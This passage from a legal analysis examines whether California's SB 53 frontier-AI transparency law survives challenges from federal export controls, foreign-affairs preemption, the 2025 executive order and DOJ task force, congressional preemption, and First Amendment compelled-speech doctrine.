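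Suppose the Defense Department pays a developer to test its model on military networks, and the contract forbids the developer to disclose the results. If SB 53 would otherwise require a summary of those results, section 5(d) lets the developer omit it. A contract saying only that the developer "may" keep the results confidential would not strictly conflict with SB 53, because the developer could publish them without breaching the contract. Section 5(d) also does not mention subcontracts, so a developer that has an agreement with a defense company rather than the government probably cannot use it.

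A developer could abuse the clause by asking a friendly agency for a very broad secrecy term. The act does not require the contract to serve national security or to predate the state duty. California could argue that a term written purely to avoid SB 53 falls outside the clause's purpose, but there is little support for that argument in the wording.

Section 5(c) also limits the benefit to developers. SB 53 does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws, so a developer charged with illegally exporting technology could not defend itself by saying that California had asked for the information.

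For incident reports, California can also accept federal rules in place of its own. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then comply with SB 53 by meeting the federal standard, but if it chooses that option, failing to meet the standard violates SB 53. If Congress enacted the seven-day reporting bill from Representative Lieu's office, for example, California could let developers file only the federal report.

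### Does SB 53 intrude on foreign affairs?

Courts have also relied on the federal government's general power over foreign affairs to strike down state laws, even ones that no federal statute forbade. Three Supreme Court cases matter most.

| Case | State law | Why the Court struck it down |
|---|---|---|
| *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968) | Oregon let foreigners inherit only if their country gave Americans similar rights and would not confiscate the inheritance | State judges were passing judgement on communist governments |
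| *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) | Massachusetts restricted state purchases from companies doing business in Burma | Congress had passed milder sanctions and let the President adjust them |
| *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) | California made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945 | The President had agreed with European governments on another way to settle Holocaust-era claims |

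Massachusetts was using its purchasing power to punish companies for dealing with a particular country. The *Crosby* decision was unanimous (Congressional Research Service, 2013). Lower courts have treated similar laws the same way. In February 2007, a federal district court permanently blocked Illinois's sanctions on Sudan (Congressional Research Service, 2007).

SB 53 names no country and gives a developer the same duties whether its customers are in Ohio or Burma, so it is not a sanction. Unlike the Oregon probate judges in *Zschernig*, officials applying SB 53 do not have to judge any foreign government. People abroad can read the reports, but the Court in that case was concerned with state laws that had more than an incidental effect on other countries.

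*Garamendi* is harder to distinguish, because the California law in that case was also a disclosure law, and the Court struck it down by only five votes to four. But California was using those disclosures to pressure European insurers over wartime claims, while the President had promised European governments that he would encourage a voluntary settlement. SB 53 concerns the safety of products that companies develop and sell now, which states ordinarily regulate, and the President has made no comparable agreement with another country about AI safety reports.

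Even a future agreement might not be enough. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court described *Garamendi* and related cases as covering a narrow set of circumstances, in which the President settles civil claims involving foreigners.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, takes a broader view of the foreign affairs power than some other courts. In *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), it struck down a California law that gave the heirs of Armenian genocide victims more time to sue insurers. No federal policy clearly conflicted with the law, but the court concluded that the law's real purpose was to take a position on foreign policy. The Legislature's stated purposes for SB 53 are public safety and transparency, so the act should survive this test too.

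### The executive order and the litigation task force

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, the order is based on the premise that a "patchwork" of state rules impedes innovation more than a light national standard would. An executive order of this kind instructs federal officials and cannot displace a state law by itself.

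The order required the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Pam Bondi created it on 9 January 2026 (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The task force could argue that the EAR are among those "existing federal regulations", but the order does not mention export controls.

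The argument about interstate commerce would also be hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on how farmers raise pigs for pork sold in the state, even though farmers elsewhere produce nearly all of that pork.

The order also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. That description could fit SB 53, although Colorado's was the only state AI law the order named. The review was due by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department that controls exports was therefore also assessing state disclosure laws. But the review was meant to refer laws to the task force, and being listed does not invalidate a state law.

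The order directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider adopting a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. To adopt such a standard, the FCC would have to show that Congress had given it power over AI developers, which would be hard because the agency regulates communications such as telephone service and broadcasting.

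The company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems in areas such as lending and hiring, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the department's intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order.

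In its announcement, the Justice Department called laws like Colorado's a threat to "national and economic security". Its legal claim, however, was that Colorado's law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by requiring or authorising discrimination based on race, sex and other characteristics, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. That claim would not work against SB 53, which does not address discrimination. The press does not appear to have reported any federal lawsuit against SB 53.

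### Could Congress displace the state laws?

Congress can preempt state AI laws, which the President cannot do, but it has so far declined. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration published a framework for national AI legislation in March 2026.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft AI bill. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced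 AI.

The draft would probably suspend most of SB 53, since companies become subject to the act's duties by training frontier models. California might try to save the transparency report requirement by arguing that it concerns a model's release, not its development. The draft relies on Congress's power to regulate commerce and does not need export controls as a justification.

If Congress enacted a federal disclosure duty, that duty could still conflict with export controls, but preemption would no longer resolve the conflict because both duties would be federal. Courts would instead try to read the two statutes so that each has effect. Congress could avoid the conflict by stating that developers need not disclose anything the EAR or ITAR restrict.

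Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono writes that members want heavier regulation but that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Londono sees this as a chance for modest federal rules.

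A law that only displaces state rules now looks unlikely because it would need Democratic votes and would give Democrats nothing in return. A bill that also imposes federal duties, like the June draft, is more plausible, with the two parties arguing over how strict those duties should be. The state laws remain in force until they agree.

### Can the federal government stop a developer from publishing?

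If a federal export control conflicts with a state disclosure law, the First Amendment limits the federal control. A rule that requires permission to publish is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government nearly lost this argument over encryption in the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to post the source code of an encryption program he had written, but federal export rules required a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate review by a court. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January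 2000, before any rehearing. Because the opinion was withdrawn, *Bernstein* is not binding precedent.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it noted that code also has a practical function and that national security could justify some regulation. It sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new export rules.

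A safety report has a stronger claim to protection than either man's code because it is ordinary prose about a matter of public concern. If BIS required developers to get a licence before publishing one, they would have a good chance of defeating the rule in court. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required licensing systems to reach decisions quickly, allow prompt court review and put the burden of proof on the government. BIS would struggle to meet those conditions because ECRA exempts it from most of the usual statute on judicial review of agencies.

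The First Amendment's protection has limits. In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge temporarily stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the government dropped the case after others published similar information. In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit refused to let a company post files for 3D-printed guns while its lawsuit continued, because of the possible harm to national security, but did not decide whether the export rules violated the First Amendment. A judge might likewise stop a developer from publishing working instructions for growing a pathogen, but SB 53 doesn't require anyone to publish such instructions.

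Model weights are a harder case than either prose or source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to communicate with each other, while weights mainly function as instructions for a machine. According to an essay in Lawfare, however, language models are models of expression and have a clear claim to be "pure speech", which would give them the strongest protection.

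In October 2026, Vagle proposed that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not weights are speech. This is sensible advice for the government too, because if BIS gave developers prompt decisions and access to a court, its rule might survive even if judges later decided that weights are speech. The dispute doesn't help a developer relying on SB 53, because no state requires it to publish weights.

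### Can a state make a developer publish?

The First Amendment also limits laws that compel speech, and it threatens SB 53 more immediately than the EAR does. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three standards that courts apply to such laws.

| Standard | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The default for laws that dictate what someone says | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws survive |
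| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome; most laws survive |

Courts used to review most factual disclosures by businesses under the lenient *Zauderer* standard. Since the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *NIFLA v. Becerra*, on notices in pregnancy centres, companies have argued more successfully that a required statement is too controversial for that standard. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to two California laws. One required social media companies to report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. The other required online businesses to assess and reduce the risk of exposing children to harmful content.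 Those assessments went to the Attorney General in confidence, so a court may strike down a reporting requirement even if the report stays private.

xAI's lawsuit against California's AB 2013 is testing how these standards apply to AI. The law requires developers to post general summaries of their training data. In March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He faulted xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

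California won that ruling on fairly narrow grounds. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of *Zauderer*, which is easier for the state to meet. He also saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recount.

xAI appealed. In a July brief, which the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) summarises, the free-speech organisation defended transparency laws as a way to break developers' monopoly on information about their systems. xAI asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse Bernal, and the court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

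A Ninth Circuit decision about climate reports may be a better guide to SB 53. On 9 November 2026, a three-judge panel let California require large companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and from the energy they buy. But according to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the panel held that two other requirements probably violate the First Amendment. One covered indirect emissions, such as those of a company's suppliers and customers. The other required companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report publicly on their climate-related financial risks. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, calls the decision a partial victory for the business groups that sued.

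The basic facts that SB 53 requires developers to disclose, such as a model's release date and languages, resemble the emissions figures that the panel allowed. The summaries of catastrophic risk look more like the financial risk reports. A developer could argue that "catastrophic risk" is the state's idea, that experts disagree about it, and that California is forcing the company to call its own product dangerous.

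California can reasonably answer that a large developer chooses its own thresholds and methods, and that the transparency report summarises what the developer did and found. If the report says a model answered 34 of 50 questions correctly, it states a fact about the product. Calling the remaining risk "low" is a judgement, but the developer makes it, not the state. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger public interest than informing investors about the climate. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislatures to ask for facts instead of judgements. SB 53 follows that advice only in part, because a framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces a risk that the state has defined.

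The requirement to publish risk summaries is therefore open to a serious challenge, at least in the Ninth Circuit. If a court struck it down, large developers could still publish the summaries voluntarily, and the EAR would treat published summaries as they do now. But a developer worried that a summary contained a controlled detail would no longer have a California duty to publish it. The decision would not bind the federal courts that cover New York and Illinois, so a developer might still have to publish the same summary under those states' laws.
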